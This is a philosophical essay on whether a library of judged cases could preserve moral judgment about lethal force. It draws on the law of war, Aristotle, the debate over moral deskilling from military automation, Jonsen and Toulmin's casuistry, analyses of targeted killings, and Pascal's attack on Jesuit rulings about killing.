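# Casuistry and case-based reasoning as a way to preserve moral judgment about lethal force

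## What would it mean to store moral judgment about killing in a set of cases?

Casuistry settles a doubtful moral case by comparing it with cases whose verdicts people already accept. Courts reason in much the same way when they follow precedent. The ethicist Albert Jonsen and the philosopher Stephen Toulmin revived casuistry in the 1980s, after a long period of disrepute. When soldiers and police officers who have made hard decisions about lethal force retire and die, what they learned about judging such cases may be lost. A written collection of their decisions, with a verdict on each, might preserve some of that learning for later people or machines, or it might help only those who already judge well.

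Suppose an army is fighting an armed group in a town. Its intelligence staff know that a man who commands a rocket crew has been using a three-storey house near the market. He was last clearly seen four days ago. At least one family lives in the house, and perhaps as many as five, but nobody has counted. An aircraft will be overhead for the next hour with a bomb that would bring down most of the building. The officer in charge can strike, wait for a better look, or send soldiers to the house.

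### What the rules of war leave open

Two rules bear most directly on the officer. The first is that an attack may aim only at fighters, civilians taking a direct part in the fighting, and military objectives, as the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) explains in its casebook on the law of war. The second, proportionality, bans attacks whose expected harm to civilians "would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated", as worded in the Red Cross study of customary law compiled by Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck. Proportionality applies in civil wars as well as in wars between states. According to an ICRC report on proportionality, even harm that is not excessive is lawful only if the attacker took all feasible precautions to avoid or reduce it.

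Under these rules, the officer may not flatten the house on the grounds that the families in it support the armed group, or bomb the whole street in the hope of catching one man. The rules are less clear about whether the officer may target the man himself while he is at home and not firing rockets. Wright (2012), in *‘Excessive’ ambiguity*, describes a dispute over whether a member of an armed group loses protection for as long as he belongs to it or only while he takes a direct part in hostilities. Support for the first, broader view was growing. If the figure at the window might be somebody else, the officer must presume a civilian. The military advantage is also hard to determine. American policy lets a commander count gains that may arise later, while the Red Cross commentary on the treaty excludes those that "would only appear in the long term". Depending on which reading the officer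 follows, the advantage of killing the rocket commander could be limited to a week without rocket fire or could include a weaker enemy next year.

The word "excessive" also lacks an agreed meaning. Wright, an American military lawyer, was preparing to deploy to Iraq in April 2007 when he asked a panel with an Israeli military planner, a Red Cross legal adviser and an American commentator whether anyone agreed on a definition. Their answers included damage that would "shock the conscience", damage that was "clearly unreasonable" and damage that was just "unreasonable". Six expected deaths in the house might be unreasonable without shocking the conscience. After reviewing the commentaries, the scholarship and the court decisions, Wright concluded that nobody can define the term, and he proposed a seven-step targeting procedure. An officer who follows such a procedure knows what to ask and in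 what order, but still has to judge whether the expected harm is excessive.

Lawyers who had to assess real bombing met the same difficulty. A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 air campaign against Yugoslavia for the prosecutor of the ICTY, the United Nations tribunal for crimes in that country, found proportionality much easier to formulate than to apply. It listed the unresolved questions: how much weight to give military advantage and civilian injury, what to include in the totals, over what period and area to measure them, and how much danger a commander must accept for his own troops to spare civilians. All of these questions come up at the house, where sending soldiers to the door may save the families and get some of the soldiers killed. The committee thought the answers might have to come case by case and might vary with the background and values of whoever decides. It wrote that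 a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander would be unlikely to assign the same values to military advantage and civilian injury. But it expected reasonable commanders to agree in many cases where the harm was clearly disproportionate.

The committee explained the rule with examples. An army may not bomb a refugee camp just because people in it are knitting socks for soldiers, but it may bomb an ammunition dump even if a farmer is ploughing a field in the area. We can make both judgments without numbers, and hardly anyone would dispute them. The case of the house falls somewhere between these two, and a casuist would begin by asking which it resembles more, and in what respect.

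### Judged cases and practical wisdom

A judged case is a described situation together with a verdict on what was right, and usually the reason for it. The committee's review contains something close to one. On 12 April 1999 a NATO aircraft launched two laser-guided bombs at a railway bridge in the Grdelica gorge in Serbia. A passenger train was crossing, and at least ten people died. The committee held that the bridge was a legitimate target, that the crew had not aimed at the train, and that they probably had less than seven or eight seconds to react. It found no sufficient basis for investigating the first bomb. Its members disagreed over whether there was an element of recklessness in launching the second after the first had hit the train. The committee was deciding whether to open a legal investigation, which is a narrower question than whether the crew did right.

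A case library is a stored collection of judged cases meant to guide later decisions. It could include the Grdelica case, along with the disagreement over the second bomb. To preserve judgment as well as outcomes, the library would have to hold practical wisdom, the ability to see what matters in a particular situation and act well on it. Aristotle gives the classic account of this ability, which he calls *phronesis*, in the *Nicomachean Ethics*.

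Aristotle ties practical wisdom to particulars because it ends in action, and people always act in some particular situation. In his example, a man who knows that light meats are wholesome, but not which meats are light, will do less for anyone's health than a man who simply knows that chicken is wholesome. An officer who can recite the ban on excessive harm but cannot tell whether the harm at this house would be excessive is like the first man. People learn particulars only through experience, which takes time. Aristotle says this is why the young can be good mathematicians, but nobody expects them to have practical wisdom.

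Aristotle concludes from this that people should attend to the "undemonstrated sayings and opinions" of the experienced no less than to proofs, because experience has taught them to see correctly. This favours keeping records, since a seasoned commander's verdict would deserve weight even where the commander cannot fully explain it. But Aristotle also distinguishes practical wisdom, which is used to command what should be done, from understanding, which is only the ability to judge soundly what someone else says about practical matters. Having understanding is not the same as having or acquiring practical wisdom. Someone who reads about Grdelica and agrees with the committee is exercising understanding, but the officer with an hour to decide needs practical wisdom.

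### The argument that automation deskills soldiers

Storing practical wisdom would matter less if armies could count on a steady supply of people who have it. But in *The Future of Military Virtue*, the philosopher Shannon Vallor (2013) warns of moral deskilling, in which machines take over decisions about force and people lose the ability to judge well because they no longer practice it.

She begins, as Aristotle does, with the idea that people acquire virtues by practising them repeatedly, at first with guidance from someone who already does so well. Virtue requires moral skill, but the skill does not guarantee virtue, since a skilled person may be unreliable or act from bad motives. When a machine selects the targets and a human supervises, the human needs a much narrower skill than deciding would require. The supervisor may have a fraction of a second to use a veto, may be watching dozens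 or hundreds of drones at once, and may tend to trust the computer over their own judgment, which researchers call automation bias.

Vallor's argument about oversight bears most directly on the value of records. She argues that overseers deserve the authority to override a decision only if they have become expert by making similar decisions themselves, with a chance to learn from their mistakes and be corrected by people who already have the expertise. If machines make those decisions, the next generation of overseers will not get this practice. Keeping a human "on the loop", able to veto the machine's next action, therefore relies on a skill that the arrangement no longer gives people a way to develop. Vallor thinks this would be a loss even if the machines made fewer errors than soldiers do, because she considers moral skill valuable in itself and because a profession without it could no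 longer claim to fight as part of a moral community.

Her remarks on remedies raise doubts about filling the gap with a case library. She writes that ethics textbooks, articles on just war and legal briefs do not by themselves produce skilful moral action, and she doubts that war games or simulators carry enough moral gravity to do so. She also grants that armies can deskill people without machines, by pushing them towards legalistic templates and decision trees. A case library would be another such template if officers used it as a lookup table.

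The argument is coherent in that if judgment comes only from practice, and automation removes the practice, judgment will run short. Vallor says that whether automation does remove it is an empirical question that depends on how people use the technology, and she offers no measurements of soldiers. Her evidence from civilian work is mixed, since automated tools devalued machinists' skills but office computers freed many workers for more demanding tasks. She allows that automation could have a similar benefit in war if it gave soldiers better information about the morally important features of a battlefield, or feedback on their own patterns of decision. The word "deskilling" also fits Aristotle's text poorly, because he says that nobody can forget practical wisdom, unlike a merely reasoned state, though he thought vice could destroy it. The argument is stronger for recruits who never acquire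 judgment than for veterans who lose it.

Two articles from 2026 apply the argument to current practice. In *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases*, Ringquist and Thompson (2026), who both teach at the US Army's Command and General Staff School, extend it from weapons to decision aids that don't show how they reach a recommendation. They argue that repeated deference shapes an officer's character as surely as repeated judgment does, because both form habits. The damage can occur even while the recommendations improve. They also suggest that an officer who routinely ignored useful tools would lack prudence, and they want staff training both with and without AI.

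Ringquist and Thompson's main example is Israel's use of targeting software in Gaza. By late 2023, the system's output was reaching officers as recommendations for lethal action within about twenty seconds. The example shows how little time for deliberation a decision aid can leave, but not that anyone's judgment declined. Ringquist and Thompson expressly exclude the possible deskilling of the leaders involved from the scope of their article.

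Güneysu's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Rise of Violence without Moral Restraints* draws on H. C. Kelman's 1973 account of how people lose their restraints against massacre. Through authorization, soldiers come to treat a successful machine as an authority whose output needs no further justification. Routine removes occasions for asking moral questions, and dehumanization reduces the dead to numbers. Güneysu also discusses the American "signature strike", in which drone crews attacked unidentified men because their behaviour fitted a pattern associated with terrorism. Humans made the final decision, often with several people watching the same video feed, and they still struck weddings. Matching a stranger's conduct against stored examples is a crude form of casuistry, and it failed when the conduct resembled those examples in ways that were not morally relevant.

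Güneysu claims to see early signs of moral deskilling in reports of Israeli soldiers in Gaza mocking the dead and showing no restraint. But Güneysu also names other causes, including permissive rules of engagement, the military imbalance and the distance between operators and the people they attack, and concedes that only further research could establish how much of the dehumanization comes from AI systems. Nigel Biggar expects soldiers to become "differently skilled" rather than less skilled, and Guha and Galliott call Vallor's prediction speculative. Güneysu replies that a different skill can be a lesser one, and that deskilling is well documented in civilian fields such as nursing. The first reply is fair but does not show that the new skill will be lesser. The second is an analogy, and a nurse losing technical tasks to a monitor is quite different from a soldier losing moral perception.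 None of these arguments is direct evidence on whether judgment about force fades without practice.

Hovd (2023), in *Tools of war and virtue*, accepts the worry about ethical deskilling but argues that the most likely cause is how technology changes what institutions can do, rather than individuals' failure to develop the right traits. If so, some of what an army knows about judging force lies in its procedures and shared memory, and a case library looks more like part of the institution officers work in than a substitute for a wise officer.

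### What a case library would have to do

The hope that a case library could make up for lost practice combines three claims, and any of them could be true while another is false.

Storing moral judgment in a set of cases could mean recording past verdicts. Suppose the officer waits, the families leave for the market in the morning, and a later review approves the decision. A clerk can write down the age of the sighting, the size of the bomb, the choice and the stated reason. But the officer may also have noticed something that was not recorded, such as an informant who seemed too eager. How much of the officer's judgment the record preserves depends on how much of what the officer saw can be put into words.

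Storing moral judgment in cases also assumes that a record can guide someone who has never practised. Aristotle was sceptical of this. In Book 10 of the *Ethics*, he attacks teachers who thought legislation was an easy matter of collecting well-regarded laws, as though choosing among them did not itself take judgment. He observes that medical textbooks describe treatments for particular classes of patient, and that they seem useful to the experienced but worthless to the inexperienced. He allows that people who study collections of laws without practised ability may become more intelligent about such things, though they will not judge rightly unless they have a natural gift. A lieutenant who has read two hundred judged cases but never decided one is in the same position as these readers, and perhaps a machine is too.

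A verdict can become outdated as war changes, so the remaining claim, that a record stays good, needs qualifying. The committee that reviewed the Yugoslav campaign observed that technology, law and public opinion about acceptable bombing had all changed between the Second World War and the Gulf conflict of 1990–91. It left open whether the fire-bombing of Hamburg, Dresden and Tokyo was lawful at the time, but said the raids would be unlawful under later treaty rules. A verdict on the house likewise depends on what a bomb of that size does to a building and how long a sighting stays reliable. Once a drone can watch the door all week, striking on four-day-old intelligence may be inexcusable, and an entry that approved it would mislead anyone who copied the verdict without its reason.

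## How does a casuist reason from settled cases to a new one?

A casuist would try to place the house near the market between the ammunition dump, which an army may bomb, and the refugee camp, which it may not. Casuists assume that we are surer of verdicts like these than of any theory that explains them. Jonsen and Toulmin came to this view partly by sitting with a government commission as it argued about medical research.

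### A commission that agreed on cases

In the 1970s, after several well-publicised abuses of research subjects, the United States set up the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects of Biomedical and Behavioral Research. According to the National Academies' *Public Moral Discourse*, its recommendations gave a central place to review boards that check whether studies protect the people in them. Jonsen was a commissioner and Toulmin a consultant. The members came from different academic, religious and philosophical backgrounds. The philosopher John Arras recounts in *Methods in Bioethics* (2017) that they put aside their disputes about principle, began with plain examples of cruelty, harm or fairness, and worked outward to the harder cases that arise in research. They could agree on those cases, but *The Abuse of Casuistry*, which Jonsen and Toulmin published in 1988, reports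 that they never agreed on their reasons.

The commission also produced the Belmont Report, a statement of general principles that bioethicists still use. Jonsen and Toulmin say the members wrote it at the end, after they had settled the practical questions. The philosopher Tom Beauchamp, who helped write the report and defends an ethics of principles, says the commission struggled with principles from 1974. So the commissioners may well have had principles in mind while they discussed cases. Jonsen and Toulmin's account is good evidence that people with different theories can reach the same verdicts, but weaker evidence that the verdicts came first, because both men took part in the commission's work and went on to build a method on the story.

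Tallmon's encyclopedia article *Casuistry* (2001) quotes Jonsen and Toulmin's definition, in which a casuist reasons from paradigm cases and analogies to an expert opinion about whether a particular duty exists and how strictly it binds. The opinion takes the form of rules or maxims that hold generally but not universally, because we can be certain of them only when the people and circumstances are typical. Jonsen and Toulmin located moral understanding mainly in recognising clear examples, such as cruelty or truth-telling, which they thought even a small child could identify. They held that a moral argument draws its strength from many considerations together, like the strands of a rope, whereas a proof is like a chain and fails if one link fails.

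### Morphology, taxonomy and kinetics

*The Abuse of Casuistry* was mainly a history, and a doctor would not have learned from it how to proceed with a dying patient. In 1991 Jonsen set out a three-step working method for hospital ethicists and named the steps after terms from the sciences.

Morphology means working out the structure of the case. The circumstances (who, what, when, where, why, how and by what means) surround the maxims at the centre. In a hard case the maxims conflict, as when a doctor's duty to do no harm conflicts with a patient's wish to stop a treatment that keeps her alive. To help clinicians find the conflict, Jonsen gave them four headings: the medical facts, the patient's preferences, the quality of life, and the wider context. Each heading leads to further questions. Tallmon points out that anyone who asks what the patient wants must also ask whether she understands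 her situation and whether somebody is pressing her.

Jonsen meant his headings for hospitals. For lethal force, the open questions listed by the committee on the Yugoslav bombing could serve as headings instead. The circumstances at the house include a four-day-old sighting, an uncertain number of families and an aircraft that will soon leave. The maxims include "force may be met with force" and "do not kill the innocent". In a response to Arras, Miller distinguishes doubt about whether a rule applies from conflict between two clear rules. The officer faces both problems. It is doubtful whether the permission to attack fighters covers this man while he is at home, and even if it does, stopping the rockets may mean killing his neighbours.

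Taxonomy means lining up cases, starting with a paradigm. Jonsen compared the casuist to an Athenian general who puts his strongest soldiers in the front rank. In his medical example, about life support, the line starts with patients whose brains have died, because nobody has a duty to treat a dead body. Patients in a persistent vegetative state come next, followed by patients with diminished mental capacity. Agreement is nearly complete at the front and decreases towards the back. At each step, the casuist asks what has changed and whether the change matters.

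Kinetics concerns how the verdict changes along the line of cases. Jonsen compared this to one billiard ball striking another and setting it rolling. The certainty of the paradigm passes to the neighbouring case, but weakens as the circumstances differ more. If they differ enough, a different maxim applies, and an unusual case can even become a paradigm itself. The comparison is misleading in one respect, since no law like the laws of motion determines how far a verdict should shift because a family lives upstairs. Jonsen left that to prudence, by which he meant practical wisdom.

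### Judging the killing of Osama bin Laden

In *Limited Force and the Fight for the Just War Tradition* (2023), Christian Nikolaus Braun applied these steps to targeted killing. He wanted to judge the American raid of 2 May 2011 on a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, as the Obama administration and the journalist Mark Bowden described it.

On that account, American intelligence had followed a courier to the compound but was not sure that bin Laden lived there. Estimates of the likelihood ranged from 30 to 95 per cent, and Obama called it a coin toss. He could flatten the compound with thirty or more bombs, which would probably kill fifty to a hundred people. He could also use smaller bombs, fire from a drone at the man who took walks in the garden, or send in commandos. He sent twenty-three Navy SEALs, partly because only a raid would let them confirm whom they had killed. The planners expected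 to kill bin Laden, but Obama said they would have taken him alive if he had plainly surrendered.

Braun found that two maxims applied to this case. One was that "there is no morally justifiable just cause other than self-defense", and the other was that preventive force is indefensible. He countered the first with the maxim that retribution can be a just cause for war, because officials also spoke of closure and of justice done. The second mattered because nobody had evidence that an attack by bin Laden was imminent.

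For his paradigm, Braun used another journalist's account of the same event. Seymour Hersh wrote that bin Laden had been a prisoner of the Pakistani authorities since 2006 and was gravely ill. In his account, Pakistan's leaders had agreed to the raid, the guards had left, the house held no weapons, and the Americans knew that bin Laden threatened no one. The administration denied this story, and Braun takes no side on whether it is true. He uses it as a realistic example of an obviously wrong killing, since even a person who thinks bin Laden deserved punishment can see that shooting a sick captive is vengeance.

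Braun placed three other American killings between the two versions. In 2009 helicopters attacked the convoy of Saleh Ali Saleh Nabhan, a senior al-Qaeda figure in Somalia. In 2011 a drone strike in Yemen killed Anwar al-Awlaki, an American-Yemeni preacher whom officials held responsible for plots against aircraft. In January 2020 drones killed the Iranian general Qassem Suleimani and nine people travelling with him as he left Baghdad airport. Braun judged each killing twice, once as retribution and once as defence against future attacks.

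| Killing | As retribution | As defence against future attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Bin Laden, in Hersh's version | Wrong: vengeance on a sick prisoner | Wrong: he posed no threat |
| Suleimani | Wrong: others died, and it risked war with Iran | Wrong: he posed a threat, but the risk of war was imprudent |
| Nabhan | Wrong: three other militants died | Right, unless the lack of anywhere to hold him decided the matter |
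| Al-Awlaki | Wrong: his companions died | Right on balance |
| Bin Laden, in the official version | Wrong: it endangered bystanders and the SEALs | Right |

The defence column best shows the kinetics. In Hersh's version of bin Laden's killing, there was no threat and so no cause to act. Suleimani's record made future attacks likely, which gave a cause to act, but he was an official of a powerful state and killing him might have started a war. Al-Awlaki also threatened further attacks, but nobody expected war with Yemen over his death, so the objection from prudence did not apply. Nabhan had links to camps that trained suicide bombers, and waiting until the danger was imminent would have put too many lives at risk. In the official version, bin Laden's case was more like al-Awlaki's and Nabhan's than Suleimani's, because Pakistan might have made trouble for the Americans in Afghanistan but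 there was no danger of war.

Braun treats the deaths of other people differently depending on whether the purpose of force is defence or punishment. If the purpose is to stop an attack, he accepts the doctrine of double effect, which permits, within limits, harm that the person using force foresees but does not intend. If the purpose is punishment, only the guilty man may die. He also argues that it would be uncharitable to make soldiers risk their lives merely to give someone the punishment he deserves. Braun could therefore defend only one of Obama's options as retribution, the drone strike aimed at bin Laden alone. He considers the raid right as defence, and he replaces the ban on preventive force with a limited permission to act before a threat becomes imminent.

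The concern about a wider war and the distinction between a threat and an old grievance came from the cases. Braun took the maxim about retribution from Thomas Aquinas, the medieval theologian whose account of just war he wants to revive. He says that his investigation confirms the maxim, yet he finds none of the killings in the table right as retribution. He admits that readers who reject punishment as a cause for war will not agree with him. He also calls the raid prudent in retrospect because the SEALs came away with valuable intelligence, but Obama could only hope for that when he gave the order.

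The choice of paradigm matters to anyone who wants to store judged cases, because the clearly wrong killing and the defensible one are the same killing under different accounts of the facts. A clerk who recorded the wrong account would also record the wrong verdict, however good the reasoning. If the entry read only "raid on compound, approved", a later commander might cite it to justify a killing meant as punishment, which Braun condemns.

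After judging the raid, Braun proposes general rules for targeted killing, but he insists that they can guide an authority's reading of the circumstances but can't replace it. Aquinas had made the same point with a besieged city whose law requires the gates to stay shut. The law is a good one, but if the guards see the enemy chasing some of the city's own defenders towards the walls, they should open the gates, because keeping them shut would defeat the law's purpose.

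### Walzer and the case without a precedent

The best-known work of casuistry about war is Michael Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). Walzer begins by assuming that "we really do act within a moral world" (quoted in *In Defense of Realism*, 1997). He was arguing against people who think war is like an earthquake, terrible but neither just nor unjust. In the preface he calls his subject practical morality, says its proper method is casuistical, and declines to debate the foundations of ethics. He works from historical cases and the experience of people who lived through them.

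Braun's *The Historical Approach and the 'War of Ethics'* describes how Walzer starts from the legal view that states have rights to sovereignty and territory, then argues for "rules of disregard" where that view gives the wrong answer. Many of his critics instead invent simple, fantastic cases to isolate one factor at a time, and revise principles and judgments until the two fit. Walzer complains that people who argue like this have no need to read military history. Both methods are useful, but recorded cases have an advantage for a case library. They may contain details whose importance nobody sees until later, whereas someone inventing a case includes only what he already thinks relevant.

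The hardest case for Walzer's method was what he called supreme emergency, a danger that is both imminent and of an unusual and horrifying kind. His example was Britain's position against Nazi Germany early in the Second World War. He argued, hesitantly, that this danger could justify bombing German cities and deliberately killing civilians, an exception to perhaps the firmest rule of war.

Joseph Boyle (1997), in *Just and unjust wars*, a critique named after Walzer's book, thinks casuistry reaches its limit here. A casuist applies norms that people already have and leaves aside where those norms come from. This is very practical, but in a sufficiently extreme situation there may be no existing norm to apply. Walzer then weighs the benefits of the bombing against the harm. Boyle objects that such calculation weakens the authority of the moral world Walzer set out to describe, because it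 lets an emergency override moral principles. He prefers the approach of the philosopher Alan Donagan, who derives precepts from basic principles and so can still reason from those principles when no precedent applies.

A defender of Walzer could keep the exception but narrow it. Primoratz finds Walzer's version too vague and proposes a "moral disaster" view, which has a similar structure but permits far less, so that deliberately killing civilians is almost absolutely wrong. This answers the worry about permissiveness better than the worry about method, because comparison with past cases doesn't supply the threshold for the exception. Waldron's *Reflections on "Supreme Emergency"* raises a further difficulty for any version, which is that the enemy might be able to use the same exception. If so, any government that believed itself close to destruction could use the verdict that excused the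 bombing of German cities.

The casuist could instead refuse the exception, since the method doesn't require adding up benefits when a situation is new. A casuist might say that the deliberate bombing of families is the paradigm of a wrongful attack, and that desperation doesn't make the case different enough. Braun leaves room for this reply, since he holds that a casuist can be led by cases without giving up general principles. It is the better answer to Boyle, but it concedes part of his point, because a casuist who refuses the exception is relying on a principle that didn't come from comparing cases.

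### Arras's criticisms and Strong's defence

Emergencies are rare, and casuists more often have trouble deciding which settled cases to compare with a new one. Arras gives the example of whether surgeons may take organs from infants with anencephaly, a fatal condition in which most of the brain is missing, for children with fatal heart defects. Supporters compared these infants with brain-dead patients, from whom surgeons already take organs. Opponents compared them with fetuses too undeveloped to survive. The National Commission had opposed any research that would shorten such fetuses' lives. Both sides reasoned by analogy from settled cases but reached opposite answers. They disagreed about which resemblance mattered, and comparing cases could not resolve that disagreement. Arras concludes that casuists need principles for deciding which resemblances are relevant, and that these principles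 will draw on contested ideas about death, personhood and the importance of good results.

A single precedent can also be hard to apply when it is unclear which of its features mattered. Karen Quinlan, whose case became a landmark for the right to refuse treatment, was in a persistent vegetative state and on a respirator. Claire Conroy had severe dementia and a feeding tube. Quinlan's case may support removing Conroy's tube if what mattered was the bleak prognosis, but it offers no support if what mattered was the respirator or the vegetative state.

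The way a case is described can also prejudge it. In *Principles and Particularity*, a 1994 article, Arras complains that early case studies in bioethics were seldom longer than a few paragraphs and took the professional's point of view. He writes a typical one himself, based on a colleague's experience, about a man in a Bronx hospital who has drug-resistant tuberculosis and won't stay in his room. The reader learns that the staff are frightened, and so takes the case to be about a conflict between liberty and public health. The case study doesn't explain how the man understands his illness or why he keeps leaving. If the targeting staff wrote the account of the strike on the house, it would have similar gaps about the families.

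Beauchamp thought that casuists expected facts alone to yield judgments, and that readers must bring their values to a case. Hanson doubts, with some reason, that facts and values can be separated so neatly. A writer who says that the commander "lived among" the families, or that he "hid behind" them, has started judging. Hanson's doubt helps the casuist against Beauchamp, but it is also a problem for anyone building a library of cases, because each entry will already contain its writer's values.

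Arras also observes that casuists must presuppose a fair amount of social agreement. He counts this partly as a strength. Members of a New York task force held different theories about surrogate motherhood but could agree that the contracts amounted to selling babies, and they needed no further agreement. It is also a weakness, because a casuist who takes his paradigms from convention has little basis for criticising it. If an army has come to regard a certain kind of strike as routine, its paradigms will include that kind of strike.

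Toulmin's early writing treated principles as little more than summaries of verdicts already reached. Jonsen later conceded that principles from theology, law and tradition can guide judgment in their own right. Arras describes the resulting view as "theory modest" rather than free of theory.

The bioethicist Carson Strong responds to five objections to casuistry. Critics say that it requires people to share views more uniformly than they do in modern societies, can't produce consensus on controversial questions, can't examine intuitions critically, gives different answers when people choose different paradigms, and can't state the grounds for its conclusions. Strong holds that four of these objections fail against Jonsen's version, which compares the new case with a single paradigm and a line of other cases. He says that all five fail against his own version, which uses at least two paradigms.

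Arras describes a hospital case that shows what another paradigm adds. A ten-month-old boy, born very early, was on a ventilator with no hope of recovery, and his parents wanted everything done. His case fell between two paradigms. In the ordinary case, sensible parents decide for their child. In an earlier case from the same unit, parents had demanded painful surgery for a baby with a fatal disorder, and the staff had refused. The staff judged the boy's case to be closer to the earlier one, because treatment was again futile and a torment to the child.

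Braun's investigation would have benefited from this. His only paradigm is a plainly wrong killing. The official raid's differences from that killing show that the raid lacked certain faults, but they don't quite show that it was right. A plainly justified killing, such as shooting a gunman who is about to fire on a crowd, would have let him also consider how closely the raid resembled a right action. Strong's method makes the result depend less on one choice of paradigm, but casuists must still choose their paradigms well. Each side in the dispute over anencephaly, for example, could have produced two paradigms of its own.

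### What the method asks of the casuist

Arras writes that, for a casuist, knowing bioethics largely means knowing the important cases and how to reason from them to a new one. The reasoning is harder to teach than the cases, which people can learn from a book. Tallmon says that deciding what is relevant is an act of practical wisdom.

Braun also asks for honesty. A clever person can nearly always find some resemblance between a convenient case and the one at hand. Pascal mocked casuists who excused sins on thin authority, and his mockery did the method lasting harm. Braun borrows a test from the Anglican casuist Kenneth Kirk, which requires anyone who wants to set a rule aside to have a real doubt about it, based on at least one fact or opinion that survives conscientious thought. The test is sound, but only the casuist can apply it to himself, so Braun gives his readers a way to check his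 judgments. He tells all the stories of the killings in one chapter, in order of date, and keeps his verdicts for the next, so that readers can reach their own first.

Arras would have students work through series of long, untidy, real cases so that they see how a principle changes from one case to the next. He also wants them to practise what he calls moral diagnosis, which means working out what a case is about. Textbooks usually do this for students by printing each case under a heading. The officer with an hour to decide has to do it himself. Before he can look for a precedent, he has to work out whether his case is mainly about a doubtful identification, the families, or the soldiers he might send to the door.

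## What happened when earlier casuists ruled on killing?

Between about 1550 and 1650, Catholic theologians compiled huge collections of judged cases. Juan Azor's handbook of 1600 ran to nearly 4,000 pages, and Antonino Diana's collection discussed some 20,000 cases. *La nouvelle casuistique et la naturalisation des normes* (Goffi, 2001) explains that the books mainly served confession. A priest cannot absolve a sin unless he can say what it was and how serious, so the manuals often compared him to a judge who passes sentence after studying the facts. Even "thou shalt not kill" needed interpreting, because a priest had to know whether it covered someone who had killed an unjust attacker.

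A priest uses a ruling written for confession to decide how to treat a man who has already acted. If the man reads it beforehand, he can take a lenient verdict as permission. This risk mattered most with killing, and Jonsen and Toulmin devoted one of their three sample studies to "The Case of the Insulted Gentleman".

Many of the casuists were Jesuits, and their rulings on killing are now best known through an opponent, the mathematician Blaise Pascal. He sympathised with the Jansenists, a strict Catholic movement at odds with the Jesuits. In his *Provincial Letters* of 1656–57, the narrator gets a friendly monk to quote Jesuit authors, which the monk does proudly. The Christian Classics Ethereal Library (CCEL) has the letters online in English. Pascal chose his quotations to shock, and the Jesuits accused him of falsifying some of them.

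### From saving a life to answering a slap

The casuists' paradigm case was a man who kills an attacker because he would otherwise die. Even this case was not fully settled. Pascal cites old church rules that imposed seven years of penance for killing in self-defence, and Braun notes that Augustine accepted force in defence of others but not of oneself.

The next case was the thief, who also attacks something a man has a right to defend, so the maxim that force may be met with force seemed to cover him. In CCEL's *Letter XIV, to the Reverend Fathers, the Jesuits*, Pascal sets out the argument that the law allows self-defence against robbers, that self-defence is often impossible without killing, and that killing is therefore allowed. But the paradigm case excused killing because the victim's life was in danger, and that danger is missing here. Exodus and the Roman Twelve Tables both forbade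 killing a thief by day if he did not use weapons. The Jesuit Leonard Lessius knew the rule in Exodus and knew that a court would punish the killer, but he still held the killer blameless in conscience if the killer could not otherwise be sure of recovering his goods. Other casuists extended the permission to killing a thief who was running away and no longer using force.

Casuists who allowed killing to protect property had to decide how much property justified it. Two of them required an article of great value in the estimation of a judicious man. In Pascal's *Letter VII* (CCEL), the narrator asks where he is to find such a man, and why nobody simply fixes a sum. The monk replies that Luis de Molina has fixed one, at six or seven ducats, and would not condemn someone who killed over a single crown. The Jesuits answered that Molina's figure was much higher. The casuist Reginald, whom Pascal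 cites against them, says only that Molina thought three, four or five ducats too little. That does not show that Molina thought six were enough, and it is hard to reconcile with the claim that he would not condemn killing over a crown. Whatever his figure was, a fixed sum lets people kill without exercising judgment, while the vaguer standard works only for people who are already judicious.

The casuists then compared an insult with a theft. They argued that if a man may chase a thief who has run off with his goods, he may also chase a man who has slapped him and run off with his honour. In the passage that Pascal quotes, they admitted that the attacker does not hold the victim's honour as a thief holds a purse, but replied that the victim can recover it in the same way, by a show of strength that wins back people's esteem. This was true only because gentlemen in their society thought so.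 The casuists treated that custom as a fact about the injury, but killing the attacker restores honour only if other people admire the killing, whereas killing a thief returns the purse whatever they think.

The casuists who allowed killing over a slap went on to allow it over words. Lessius and another Jesuit, Hereau, argued that a slanderer robs a man of the same honour as someone who strikes him, so the man may lawfully defend himself in the same way, even if the story is true but can't be proved in court. Others allowed killing over being called a liar, and allowed monks to kill critics who threatened to publish their community's scandals. Lessius also used honour to remove the limit on killing over property. He said that nobody may kill over an apple unless losing it would be dishonourable, because then the owner is defending his honour.

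Each of these cases resembles the one before it. A slap is like a theft in that someone has taken something, and a theft is like an assault in that someone has violated a right. But a slap does not threaten a man's life, and only that threat excused killing in the first case. In Jonsen's account of kinetics, a verdict becomes less certain as cases move away from the paradigm. These casuists kept the same certainty throughout because they compared each new case with the previous one and stopped comparing it with the paradigm.

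Earlier casuists did limit their rulings on killing, but the limits did not last. Reginald thought that killing a slanderer was defensible in theory, but that people should follow the opposite opinion in practice, because otherwise there would be too many murders. In CCEL's *Letter XIII, to the Reverend Fathers of the Society of Jesus*, Pascal traces how the ruling on killing someone over a slap changed from book to book. Lessius had called such killing defensible in theory but said it should not easily be permitted in practice. Escobar, a compiler of Jesuit opinions, reported that others judged it safe in practice if the killer avoided hatred and public disorder. By 1644 the Jesuits at Caen were teaching that it was permitted, without distinguishing theory from practice.

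The Jesuits replied that Lessius had condemned the practice. Pascal answered that the words they quoted come from number 92 of the chapter, where Lessius discusses slander, and that he deals with the slap at numbers 79 and 80. On this point Pascal was right to insist on the context, and a reader could check his references. The quarrel also shows how easily people can attach a verdict to the wrong case, even when they quote directly from the source.

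### An authority for either answer

A large collection will contain contradictory verdicts, so casuists needed a rule for handling them. Most adopted probabilism, which the Dominican Bartolomé de Medina first set out. He taught that a person may act on a probable opinion "even though the opposing opinion is more probable", as quoted in the Catholic Encyclopedia's *Probabilism*. "Probable" here means supported by arguments or authorities good enough to persuade prudent people.

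This rests on the probabilists' sensible idea that a doubtful law does not bind. If a man has good reason to think that Friday has not yet begun, he may eat meat. He need not follow the strictest published opinion. But a mistake about killing, unlike a mistake about Friday, ends another person's life. The Catholic Encyclopedia states that probability does not suffice where another person's established rights are concerned, and that limit ought to have mattered here. Someone who isn't sure whether he has paid a debt must pay at least a share of it, in proportion to the doubt. It would be strange if a man who wasn't sure whether he might kill could settle the doubt entirely in his own favour. A casuist could reply that the man who struck him had forfeited his right to life, but that was the point in doubt.

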